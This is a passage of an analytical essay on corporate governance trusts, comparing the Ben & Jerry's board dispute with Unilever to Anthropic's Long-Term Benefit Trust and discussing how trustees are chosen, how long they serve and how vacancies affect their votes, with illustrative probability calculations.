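Fried and Reiter give Mittal a large role in these events and describe her as increasingly focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, both on the board and at the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she ran. The timing fits their account, because the board's inquiry began the year after she became chair. The 2022 settlement also gave her the right to propose which groups would receive Unilever's money, and an arbitrator later found that Unilever had reasonably rejected her first choices.

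But Mittal did not act alone. Van den Hoek, relying on the board's complaint, reports that the directors unanimously found that sales in the West Bank conflicted with the brand's integrity. When the board voted to sue Unilever, only two directors, both Unilever appointees, voted against it. Cohen and Greenfield, who no longer had any control, publicly supported the decision to end sales in the territories. A different chair might have put other subjects on the agenda, but Mittal's colleagues could have outvoted her and did not. The independent directors had chosen one another, so it is not surprising that none of them dissented.

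Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has since called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and even if true, they don't show whether the board was right about the license.

Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes that he and Reiter discuss in their paper. He discloses this in the paper, but not which dispute it was or which side hired him. His involvement is a reason to check the paper's more debatable judgments, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

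One of these is that the directors went beyond their mission. Fried and Reiter say that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that its charter called the mission "nonpartisan". Van den Hoek quotes more of the mission statement, which also commits the company to seeking "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". A director could honestly read that sentence as covering the West Bank, though Unilever could just as honestly reply that buying an ice-cream company did not mean agreeing to take positions on foreign policy.

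The damage to investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period around the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after Unilever had failed to buy GSK's consumer-health business and an activist investor had joined its board. The boycott probably added to his troubles but can't explain all of them.

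If the directors mainly wanted to keep their company out of the territories, they got part of what they wanted. Zinger received the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, not the English one, and Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licenses the sales. But if they wanted the sales to end, they made matters worse, because they lost the power to refuse to renew the license later. They also lost the board itself, and with it the power to defend the rest of the mission.

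The directors were willing to impose a cost both at the Waterbury plant in 2008 and in 2021, but the comparison suggests that they went wrong in 2021 because they had no good plan for getting anything in return. In 2008 they asked Unilever for something it could do cheaply and without publicity. In 2021 they announced a policy that depended on Israeli law, a licensee who opposed it and a parent company that controlled the staff.

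### Three companies and the ones left out

Fried and Reiter base their warning on three companies: Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which they consider failures, and Anthropic, which had not yet had a crisis. Three cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, and they partly concede this when they say that such arrangements might work indefinitely. OpenAI is also a doubtful case of double trouble, because its directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety. And they count Ben & Jerry's as a failure even though its board avoided an open fight for 20 years.

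The sample may also be biased toward guardians who do too much, because a board that fights its owner ends up in court and in the newspapers. If guardians quietly let every decision pass, outsiders would have trouble telling their company from one that never needed restraining.

The choice of companies matters too. Fried and Reiter exclude two well-known companies with self-appointed guardians and public investors because their missions depend on the company's profits. A trust that supports a school has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey. A foundation that pays for medical research and humanitarian work appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both have lasted for decades. But a Hershey trustee who sacrificed profit would have less money for the school, while an OpenAI director might have to sacrifice profit to keep people safe.

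This is a fair reason to exclude them from a study of sharp conflicts between investors and guardians, but it means the study can't show that self-appointed guardians are dangerous in general. Hershey and Novo Nordisk suggest that guardians without principals can be stable when they have a measurable goal, so the open-ended mission may cause more of the trouble than the lack of principals. Guardians with a measurable goal can still face disputes. In 2002, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single stock, and gave up after local protests and a legal challenge by Pennsylvania's attorney general.

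Reuters is a closer comparison. When the news agency sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to a body whose trustees can outvote all other holders to protect the independence of its news. No public breakdown like the one at Ben & Jerry's has followed. Fried and Reiter could answer that Reuters sells reliable news, so its mission seldom hurts investors. If so, missions conflict with profit to different degrees. Anthropic's mission sometimes helps its business, because companies and governments prefer AI they can trust.

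### What an override does to commitment

Fried and Reiter favor a stockholder override because it discourages guardians from going too far. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors really dislike a plan. The paper accepts that the override also makes guardians less able to protect the mission, but argues that investors probably wouldn't use it if humanity were actually at risk.

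That argument works best when trustees are least needed. If everyone could see that a model threatened humanity, the founders and investors would probably stop it themselves. Trustees matter most when the evidence is unclear and the people who would profit from a release interpret it more optimistically. Stockholders could then sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable and remove their powers. A trustee who expected this might not object at all, so an override meant to keep trustees from doing too much could lead them to do too little.

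Unilever may also have had little need for an override. It sold the business that the Ben & Jerry's directors were fighting over and cut off money to the foundation they supported, and then Magnum changed the rules so that they had to leave. Fried and Reiter, who call the directors "fully insulated" because the owner could not simply dismiss them, reply that Magnum's changes may be unlawful and came only after four costly years. Still, van den Hoek judged in early 2025 that control of board seats protected the mission surprisingly well, but by the following January every independent director had gone.

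At Anthropic, the override makes it very hard for trustees to do too much against the founders' wishes. Whoever chooses Anthropic's trustees should therefore worry more about candidates who would do too little. At a company without an override, the risk of choosing an activist would matter more.

### Signs of commitment in a candidate

Almost every candidate will claim to care about the mission, so it is more useful to look at how they have acted on their convictions when they stood to lose something. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them. Resigning to start a rival is weaker evidence, because it can make the dissenter rich.

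Among Anthropic's trustees, Ben Bernanke has the best-known record of making unpopular decisions. His rescue of banks in 2008 angered so many people that 30 senators voted against giving him a second term at the Federal Reserve. That shows he can bear public anger, but the banks wanted to be rescued. A trustee of Anthropic would more likely have to disappoint people they work with, including some who had welcomed their appointment.

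A history of dissent is not enough, since activists have one too. A recruiter could ask about a time when the candidate kept a strong personal belief out of a job because the job did not cover it. A good example would be a judge upholding a law she disliked. The recruiter should also ask the candidate's opponents in past disputes whether the candidate listened to them.

Candidates should also write down how they interpret the mission before they join. In a useful statement, a candidate would name some decisions that Anthropic's stated purpose should govern and some that it should not, explain what evidence would justify a costly delay, and admit where they are unsure. If Ben & Jerry's had asked its directors in 2018 whether the company's mission covered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Unilever might have learned of the disagreement three years before the announcement.

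A clever candidate could write a two-page statement that commits to nothing, and a company could use the statements to reject anyone likely to cause trouble. AI also changes so fast that a good statement might be out of date in a year. Trustees could revise their statements when they are reappointed and explain what changed, which would help colleagues judge whether a trustee had learned something or had gradually stopped objecting.

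Willingness to resign matters because a trustee who can't bear to lose the position is easy to pressure. Candidates who don't need the fee or the prestige are harder to pressure. But resignation can be an easy way out of a fight. When the last independent directors of Ben & Jerry's resigned on principle, only the owner's appointees remained on the board. A recruiter should ask candidates what they would try before resigning, and whether they would publish their reasons.

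### A profitable model with ambiguous evidence

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to earn $2 billion a month. The model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. Its safeguards stop most attempts to misuse it, but outside testers disagree about how well the safeguards would work against determined criminals. The testers' estimates of the chance of a disaster range from 1% to 10%, and a disaster would do $500 billion of damage. If the safeguards do have a weakness, two more months of testing would have an even chance of finding it in time, but the delay would cost the company $4 billion.

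A trustee who agrees with the founders on everything would probably ask what they think and accept the answer. The founders might be right, but the trustee would have added nothing. An activist trustee who had long opposed military uses of AI might offer to support the release if Anthropic gave up its defense contracts. That would cost the company money without making the power grid any safer.

A committed trustee would compare the $4 billion cost of the delay with the damage the tests would prevent. If the chance of disaster is p, the tests would prevent expected damage of p × 0.5 × $500 billion, which exceeds $4 billion when p is above 1.6%. Most of the testers' range for p is above 1.6%, so the delay looks worthwhile.

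However, a rival may be about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Fried and Reiter warn that if only one or two companies have guardians, other companies will take up any opportunities those companies abandon. If three-quarters of the expected damage would happen anyway, the delay would prevent only a quarter as much, and p would have to exceed 6.4%. Some of the testers' estimates are above that figure and some are below it. A trustee who still insisted on the full delay might cost the company billions for very little safety.

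A cheaper option might be for Anthropic to release the model first only to customers it had vetted, and watch for attempts to get around the safeguards. If that cost $1 billion and was as likely to reveal the weakness, it would be worth doing whenever p exceeded 1.6%, even with the rival's model on the market. These figures are invented, and real estimates would be much less precise, but the calculation shows which facts the trustee should press the company to investigate.

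If the directors refused a limited release, the trustees would have to decide whether the danger justified replacing some of the directors. They would also have to accept that they might never be proved right. If the true chance of disaster was 5%, then 19 times out of 20 nothing would have gone wrong anyway, and the company would have lost money without preventing any harm. Investors would call that doing too much. A trustee who didn't object to the full release would usually escape blame, so the trust needs trustees who can live with looking overcautious most of the time.

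## Who chooses the trustees, for how long, and how they are replaced

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves, after consulting the company about the candidates.

### How the Trust fills its seats

Anthropic's board spent a year searching and interviewing before it named the first five trustees. Anthropic said it wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI. The directors at the time included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Several founding trustees led organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded, which is not very surprising given who was on the board.

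The trustees vote on every later appointment, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, the company's outside lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Each term lasts one year, which the lawyers described as a way to make sure that trustees' peers reevaluate them often.

The lawyers compared this system to the way directors of a hospital or other commercial nonprofit choose their successors. The voting is similar, but a state attorney general can investigate a nonprofit hospital whose board abuses its position. The Trust is not a charity, and the only enforcers the lawyers mention are the company and certain stockholders. If the trustees kept choosing poor successors, it is hard to see who else could take them to court.

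The Trust is young enough that outsiders can trace who chose whom. Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were the only trustees when Richard Fontaine joined. Bahl and Robinson left as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar arrived, so they probably voted on him too. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar then chose Ben Bernanke, and after Cuéllar left, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke chose Christopher Stubbs. Shah has presumably voted on all four newcomers, and he is the only remaining trustee appointed by the company's board.

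### Renewal, removal and voting

Anthropic's announcements and its lawyers' article leave out most of the other rules, including whether trustees vote on their own renewal, how many terms they may serve, and whether fellow trustees can remove them before a term ends. They also don't give a quorum or specify whether a majority means more than half of the trustees in office or more than half of all five seats.

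The trust agreement should settle these questions, but it was still unpublished in early October 2026. Loops pointed out that it might contain further rules on selecting trustees. The Voting Agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trustees can elect to the board. The charter then in force implied that the Trust was a party to that agreement. There is no evidence that the Voting Agreement restricted the trustees, and startups' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing. The definition of a majority is the first clause to look for, because the effect of an empty seat depends on it.

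If a trust agreement doesn't cover these matters, American law usually lets a majority act for all the trustees when there are three or more, and lets the remaining trustees carry on when someone leaves. Courts can remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty. Anthropic's lawyers have probably replaced some of these defaults with their own rules, which could have weakened the Trust by accident. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that an agreement could easily leave the Trust "disempowered for practical purposes" even if nobody who drafted it wanted that.

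Past departures provide little evidence about how renewal works. Bahl and Robinson had each served more than two years by January 2026, so their colleagues must have renewed them at least twice. Anthropic reported that their terms had ended, which could mean that they declined another term or that they were not given one. In Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Robinson said he was grateful that the company still had leaders "who care deeply about its mission", but he could have said this in either case.

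Trustees cannot easily rewrite the rules for their own benefit. According to the lawyers' article, they could agree on a major amendment with the company's directors only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, an amendment needs the consent of both the trustees and the stockholders, or of a supermajority of stockholders acting alone. If these votes count shares as general stockholder votes do, the founders can block any change through their Class F share. In that case, five trustees who wanted to give themselves ten-year terms or end the duty to consult the chief executive would have to persuade the founders first.

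### Entrenchment and dilution

A governance trust can become entrenched or diluted over time. It is entrenched when no one else can correct or replace the trustees or the people who picked them. It is diluted when appointments, vacancies or rule changes weaken its oversight while its formal structure remains. A reform aimed at one problem can easily make the other worse, because the same rule can cause both.

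Self-election protects the Trust from investors, since a fund could buy billions of dollars' worth of Class A shares without getting a vote on any trustee. But people tend to admire those who think as they do, so the first trustees might pass on their outlook indefinitely, along with any blind spots. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's also chose one another, and none of them dissented over Israel. The risk at Anthropic would grow if, as Mowshowitz expects, the Trust runs the company once enough of the founders have left.

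So far, the trustees have not obviously chosen people like themselves. A group from global health and effective altruism chose Fontaine, a national security expert, and later trustees added a judge, an economist and a physicist. The group seems to have chosen Fontaine to fill a gap in its knowledge. According to Anthropic, Shah said when Fontaine joined that Fontaine's background would help guide the company through AI's "impact on global security".

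A less favorable explanation is that the company, which gives its views on every candidate, may have steered the trustees toward choosing people who impress governments and investors. This could cause dilution, in which the trustees as a group become less interested in catastrophic risk even if each new appointment is excellent. Outsiders can't tell from the appointments alone which explanation is right, because a company that wanted strong oversight and one that wanted prestige would both have welcomed Bernanke.

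One-year terms let trustees quickly replace a colleague who has stopped reading the reports, but they also let three allies on a full Trust drop the other two members as their terms expire and choose replacements who agree with them. The Trust could become unanimous within a year without anyone breaking a rule. With only three trustees, two allies may be enough. In the summer of 2024, when the only trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, any two of them might have been able to drop the third and then fill three seats, though there is no sign that anyone tried.

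Longer terms make it harder for a majority of trustees to remove dissenters. If each trustee served five years and one seat came up every year, three allies would need two to five years to drop two dissenters, and would have to keep their own seats in the meantime. A ban on second terms would go further, since trustees who can't be reappointed have no reason to please the people who make appointments. Judges on Germany's constitutional court, for example, serve a single term of up to twelve years.

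A single term of four or five years, with early removal only for neglect or misconduct, seems better than annual renewal for a body that may have to oppose the people it works with. It would also suit Anthropic's new board, whose directors will serve three-year terms. At present, a trustee who questions a director's work comes up for renewal well before the director does. Long terms have real drawbacks, because AI changes quickly and a bad appointment would last, but the trustees could deal with the worst appointments by allowing four of the five to remove a colleague.

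### When consultation becomes a veto

The duty to consult is sensible because Anthropic may know that a candidate has applied for a job there, advises a competitor or once leaked a confidential document. Trustees who never asked might appoint someone with a conflict they could easily have discovered. They must consider the company's views but do not have to follow them.

But consultation could gradually turn into a veto. Suppose the trustees draw up three names for each vacancy, and each time Dario Amodei expresses mild doubts about the person most likely to challenge him. The trustees think all three would do well, and whoever they pick will have to work with him, so they choose one of the others. After five appointments, the Trust would contain nobody he had doubts about. He wouldn't have refused anyone, and each decision would have looked reasonable to the trustees at the time.

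The consultation is also circular, because trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the directors advise on who should become a trustee and perhaps decide whether trustees stay. A director who wants to be re-elected has some reason to prefer undemanding trustees.

The company also has the stronger legal position. It can enforce the trust agreement, so it could presumably challenge an appointment the trustees made without consulting it, but nobody has a matching right to complain that the trustees deferred too much to the company.

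The trustees could limit the company's influence and still learn what it knows about candidates. They could settle on a first choice before asking the company for comments, and ask it to put any objection in writing with its reasons. Written reasons would make it easier to tell a warning about a conflict of interest from a vague feeling that someone might be difficult. The trustees could also publish the number of objections they received each year and how often they appointed the candidate anyway, without naming the candidates.

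### What an empty seat does to a vote

Vacancies can cause dilution without anybody making a bad appointment. Suppose the trustees are deciding whether to remove a director, and each of them would independently vote for removal with probability 0.6. With five trustees, removal needs three votes, so the chance that it passes is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for removal. The same method gives the results for a smaller Trust.

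| Trustees in office | Votes needed | Chance of removal if votes are independent | Chance if trustees act as a bloc half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 3 | 48% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 22% | 41% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a trustee is to vote for removal. Real votes are also correlated, because trustees read the same reports and talk to one another. The last column allows for this by assuming that all the trustees vote together half the time, with a 60% chance of favoring removal when they do. This makes the differences between rows smaller but doesn't eliminate them. If the trustees always voted together, the chance would be 60% in every row, and vacancies wouldn't affect the vote.

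If a majority of the trustees in office is enough to remove the director, losing one of five trustees does more harm than losing two, because four trustees can tie, which leaves the director in place, and three cannot. A smaller Trust isn't always less likely to remove a director. If each trustee had only a 40% chance of favoring removal, three trustees would remove the director 35% of the time and five would do so 32% of the time. At OpenAI, empty seats helped the directors who wanted to dismiss Sam Altman.

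The most damaging rule, in the last row, always requires three votes because the Trust is supposed to have five members. If only three trustees were serving, they would all have to agree, so a single cautious trustee could protect any director.

This rule would have mattered for much of the Trust's history. Between December 2023 and November 2026, the Trust had three members for about 22 months and four for about 13. On the assumptions above, the three-member Trust was either nearly as likely as a full Trust to remove a director or only about a third as likely, depending on how the trust agreement defines a majority.

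The trustees made all four of their known appointments to the board when the Trust had three members. But these appointments don't show that a depleted Trust could have handled a conflict, because agreeing to appoint Reed Hastings is much easier than agreeing to remove someone the chief executive wants to keep.

The Trust went 14 months without adding anyone to its three remaining trustees. Spending some months to find a good trustee is reasonable, but Anthropic's board had earlier found five in about a year. Money should not have been the obstacle, because the lawyers' article describes a broad right to request company resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The one-year term also weakens the argument for waiting, since the trustees could have let a disappointing appointment lapse.

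### The nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select or recommend a company's candidates for the board. A controlled company is exempt, apparently because a holder with more than half the votes can protect its own interests. This exemption allowed Anthropic to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, as Reuters reported. She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's registration statement.

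At most listed companies, a nominating committee has great influence over elections because thousands of scattered stockholders vote for whichever candidates the company nominates. Anthropic's committee has far fewer voters to influence. Popular AI notes that the Trust and the founders' company can together elect every director. Daniela Amodei already has one of the seven votes in the founders' company, so serving on the committee adds little to her influence over the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control.

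The committee could suggest names for the Trust's four seats, interview candidates or check their backgrounds. The trustees could ignore its advice unless an agreement obliges them to follow it. But if they had no staff to run a search, they might come to rely on the committee, and then Anthropic's president would help decide which names they saw.

The committee could have more influence after directors join. Nominating committees usually recommend which directors should sit on the board's other committees, and often organize the board's review of its own work. If Anthropic's committee recommends committee members, the company's president has a say in who judges the safety of the company's models. The safety and risk committee had only two members in October 2026, so the recommendation of a third could decide how it resolves disagreements. The full board would normally have to approve the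 choice, but the Trust's directors are sure of a majority only when all their seats are full.

Sitting on the nominating committee does not give anyone a vote on trustees. But the existing trustees must consult the directors about new ones, and the board may well ask the committee to prepare its response. If it does, a senior manager on the committee would help write the company's opinion of people who might later have to consider replacing her brother. As a director, though, she would be consulted anyway.

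The exemption therefore matters less than it might at an ordinary company, but Anthropic gains too little from it to justify the conflict. It has enough outside directors to fill the committee, and they could ask Daniela Amodei for her opinion without giving her a vote.

### Appointments to AI ethics boards

Other technology companies have appointed outsiders to ethics boards, which advise on products or rule on disputes but don't elect directors. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier studied these boards in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They think the first appointments deserve special care, because a mistake can destroy the whole board, and they suggest that it will often be best to leave these appointments to a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise. They expect the board to be more independent if it chooses its own members after that, because a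 company that kept control of appointments could change the board's direction over time.

Google's experience illustrates the concern about the first appointments. In 2019, it named eight people to an outside council on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

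Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta first picked four co-chairs, then chose the other early members together with them. Members serve up to three terms of three years each. The board's charter allows members to be removed for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

Anthropic's present system follows the advice on later appointments. A formation committee might have been a better way to choose the first trustees, because it could have included people from outside the company and its circle of funders. Meta's rule on removal would also be worth copying, but it would protect Anthropic's trustees only if their terms were longer. With the current terms, colleagues who are barred from removing a trustee over a vote could wait a few months and decline to renew the term without giving a reason.

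Experience with ethics boards isn't enough to determine who should choose people with legal power. In 2022, nine of the twelve members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. Axon had evidently chosen people who were willing to object, but they could only object and resign. Anthropic's trustees are more useful because they can replace directors, but that power also gives others a stronger reason to influence who becomes a trustee.

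### An outside nominating committee

The closest precedent for letting outsiders choose trustees is the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, which protects the independence of Reuters news. A nomination committee picks its trustee candidates. The committee has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, alongside existing trustees and representatives of the company. Trustees serve five-year terms, renewable up to a limit.

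Outside members on a selection committee make it harder for trustees to keep choosing their friends. A member from a press association can propose someone no sitting trustee has met, and a judge has little to gain from pleasing the company. Anthropic could ask a scientific academy, a judges' association and a university to appoint members to such a committee. The trustees could still tell the committee which skills the board lacks.

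Such a committee's main fault is that its members don't bear the consequences of their choices. They probably have other jobs and meet rarely, so they may prefer a distinguished candidate whom nobody will criticize. Anthropic's trustees already lean that way, and a committee of eminent outsiders might never propose a 35-year-old who knows how to detect a faulty safety test.

Outside nomination also does not guarantee that trustees will be strict. In 2007, the Thomson family's company wanted to take control of Reuters, although Reuters's rules barred anyone from owning more than 15%. The trustees agreed to the deal after the buyer accepted the principles that protected the news service. This may have been the right decision, since Reuters joined a richer company and kept its reputation for independence. But the case shows that even well-chosen trustees can set aside their best-known safeguard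 if a buyer persuades them.

### Judges and attorneys general

Courts seem an obvious choice to appoint trustees, because judges are used to making decisions that powerful people dislike. Hawaii tried this with the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that owns a large part of the state's private land and supports schools for Hawaiian children. A princess who died in 1884 left instructions for the justices of the kingdom's supreme court to fill vacancies among its five trustees, and the state's justices later did the same.

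By the 1990s, the trustees included former leaders of both houses of the legislature, and each trustee earned nearly a million dollars a year. In 1997, several prominent citizens published an essay accusing the trustees of mismanagement and the justices of making political appointments. Most of the justices soon gave up appointing trustees. The state's attorney general, Margery Bronster, led an effort to remove the trustees. The state senate refused to confirm her for another term, but the trustees were gone by the end of 1999.

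The justices were probably good at deciding cases, but their power to fill a lucrative job gave politicians a reason to seek their favor. A court that appointed trustees for a company worth more than a trillion dollars could face the same pressure. Judges would also have little basis for comparing AI experts.

The case supports giving an outside official the power to remove trustees, which Anthropic's arrangement seems to lack. But an attorney general's attention depends on politics and can shift. The conditions that California and Delaware imposed on OpenAI may also change. If OpenAI's structure held back a share sale, one observer quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify the October 2025 agreement. An official with power over appointments at a leading AI company would face even more lobbying, including from governments that wanted access to its models.

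### Interest groups and employees

A trust could also reserve seats for particular groups. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, fills half of its sixteen voting board seats through a nominating committee. Groups representing network operators, managers of national domains, the wider domain-name community and individual users choose most of the others. Reserving seats brings in people who understand the system and would notice a decision that harmed their part of it.

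Organized groups get the seats, which is a problem for people who have no group to represent them. Companies that sell domain names have their own place in ICANN's structure, while few ordinary people who visit websites know that ICANN exists. At Anthropic, customers, cloud providers and civil society groups could all make a case for a seat. But Anthropic created the Trust largely for the general public, which has no organization to claim a seat for it, and people not yet born can't choose a representative.

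Employees are easier to identify and know far more about the company. German law gives them half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, who usually comes from the stockholders' side, can break a tie. Employees at an AI company would know which candidates could follow a technical argument and which had a reputation for backing down. A trustee they had elected might also win their support more easily in a dispute, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

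But employees work for the managers whom trustees may have to restrain, and they often own shares in the company. Even legal protection doesn't always keep workers' representatives independent. Volkswagen's managers secretly paid for luxury trips and other favors for leaders of its works council. In 2008, a court sentenced the council's former head, who had also sat on the supervisory board, to prison.

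Anthropic could get much of the benefit of having employees choose trustees by letting them nominate candidates in a secret ballot and leaving the choice to others. Managers would then have less to gain from pressuring employees, and trustees would hear about people the company might not have mentioned.

### Choosing by lot

A lottery is difficult to influence, and Venice relied on this to choose its doge, the head of the republic, from 1268 until 1797. Only nobles could take part. They drew lots to form a small group, which elected a larger one, which was then reduced by lot, and so on until a final group of 41 chose the doge. A family that wanted to buy the election could not know whom to bribe until late in the process.

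Few people would want to draw Anthropic's trustees from the whole population. A more sensible lottery would start with a list of qualified candidates. Its main fault is that chance ignores the balance of skills. Suppose the list has 20 names, of whom four are specialists in AI alignment. If lots fill all five seats, the probability of getting no specialist is

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.28.

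The organizers could avoid this by drawing one trustee from the four specialists and the other four from the rest. Someone would still have to decide who belonged on the list, so a lottery moves part of the fight over appointments to an earlier stage. A lottery would be more useful for choosing an outside nominating committee, where a mixture of skills matters less and nobody needs years to learn the job.

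### A deadline for filling vacancies

None of these choosers is clearly better than the trustees at making ordinary appointments. Trustees know the work, can see which skills they lack, and have more reason than a distant judge to care whether a new colleague is good at the job. The case for outsiders is much stronger when trustees leave seats empty or keep choosing people like themselves.

The Trust could therefore let trustees keep electing their successors but give them six months to fill a vacancy, after which an outside nominating committee would fill it. Under this rule, the committee would have taken over the search for Jason Matheny's successor in June 2024 and the search for Paul Christiano's that October. The Trust could have had five members well before it elected Hastings in May 2025.

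A six-month deadline might lead trustees to rush, since Anthropic's board took twice as long in its first search. But that search had to fill five seats, and a standing list would give trustees candidates to consider from the start of the next one. If the duty to consult did not apply to the committee's choice, the company would also lose its chance to be consulted by delaying. The trustees could still reject a candidate with a serious conflict of interest, provided they told the committee why and let it choose again.

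Some trustees will dislike having strangers fill their seats, but they can prevent it by appointing someone in time. The committee might go years without choosing anybody. To be ready, it would need a small budget, a current list of candidates, and members whom neither the company nor the trustees could dismiss.

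## How appointments change outsiders' trust

Few of the people affected by Anthropic's decisions will ever meet a trustee or read a risk report. Most know the Trust only as a list of names, so each new appointment affects how much they rely on it.

Outsiders can be wrong to rely on the trustees. Trust, in the everyday sense, is outsiders' attitude toward the trustees, while trustworthiness is whether the trustees would do their job under pressure. Appointing a former chair of the Federal Reserve can increase trust within a day, but any change in trustworthiness may take years to show.

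### What outsiders trust the trustees to do

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people goes beyond relying on them. Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but if he had slept late one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. People who trust someone leave something they care about in that person's power, allow them some freedom in how to look after it, and expect goodwill. Anthropic's trustees have much of this freedom because they decide what it means for the company to balance its aims "responsibly".

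Baier also proposed judging whether trust is healthy by asking whether each side could learn what the other is relying on without the relationship breaking down. Suppose Anthropic's managers counted on the trustees being too polite to object to a release. They could hardly tell the trustees this, because a self-respecting trustee would then start objecting.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, put more weight on incentives in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In his account, we trust someone to do a particular thing when they have reason to take our interests seriously, usually because both sides want the relationship to continue. By this standard, the public can hardly trust Anthropic's trustees, since it has no relationship with them that it could end. A trustee's wish to protect their reputation may replace such a relationship, but only if the public would hear about a failure.

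The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and in later talks that institutions should give outsiders checkable evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. She thought rebuilding trust was the wrong aim, because more trust in people who don't deserve it does harm. She also warned that publishing a great deal of information can leave people no better able to judge.

Different outsiders want the trustees to do different things. The public relies on them to stop the company from creating dangers that ordinary people can neither see nor refuse. Employees need them to listen to warnings that managers have ignored, but not to wreck a company that many employees partly own. Regulators can't watch every decision, so they may count on trustees to notice problems between inspections, although a regulator that relies on them too much might neglect its own checks.

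Investors mostly want the trustees to be predictable. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to Time. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted a company spokesperson saying that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or the president. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said stability was key to the design but that she could imagine a repeat of the OpenAI episode.

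Israel's answer would reassure an investor, but it should worry almost everyone else, because if the trustees could never bring about a chief executive's dismissal, they could not do so even when it was deserved.

### An appointment as evidence

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a governance trust would act under pressure. Call a trust that would act real, and one that would not decorative. An eminent person then accepts a seat. If such a person would accept with probability 0.6 when the trust is real and 0.4 when it is decorative, Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new belief that it is real:

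(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

The rise from 30% to 39% is small because people accept seats on decorative bodies for ordinary reasons. They may like the fee or the prestige, want to learn about AI, or hope to improve the body from inside.

Now suppose that nobody joins, but the trust publishes its agreement, which shows that its powers are effective. If a real trust would do this with probability 0.7 and a decorative one with probability 0.1, the same 30% confidence that the trust is real rises to 75%. Publication is stronger evidence than an eminent appointment because a decorative trust can find an eminent trustee fairly easily but can't easily publish powers it doesn't have.

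| What the outsider learns | Probability if the trust is real | Probability if it is decorative | Belief that it is real, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eminent person accepted a seat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |
| At least one of five eminent candidates accepted | 0.99 | 0.92 | 32% |
| Someone who would probably refuse a decorative seat accepted | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |
| The trust published an agreement showing effective powers | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |
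| The trust published no such agreement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 13% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even the 75% may be too high, because a document can show that trustees are able to act but not that they would.

The last row is awkward for Anthropic, whose trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. Anyone who would become more confident in the trust after seeing an effective agreement has to become less confident while none is published. How much less depends on why trusts keep their agreements private. If cautious lawyers stop most effective trusts from publishing too, the lack of a published agreement is only weak evidence against Anthropic's trust.

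The second row shows what happens when outsiders hear about acceptances but not refusals. A company that asks one eminent person after another will probably get somebody eventually, whether or not its trust is real. If it asked five people, each deciding independently, outsiders would learn almost nothing from the news that one had accepted. Anthropic has not said how many people turned down a seat.

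It is also a mistake to count each new trustee as independent evidence. Four independent acceptances would raise the 30% to 68%. But Christopher Stubbs knew that Ben Bernanke had already joined, and Bernanke knew that Richard Fontaine had. Each may have assumed that the others had checked the arrangement, in which case four acceptances are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

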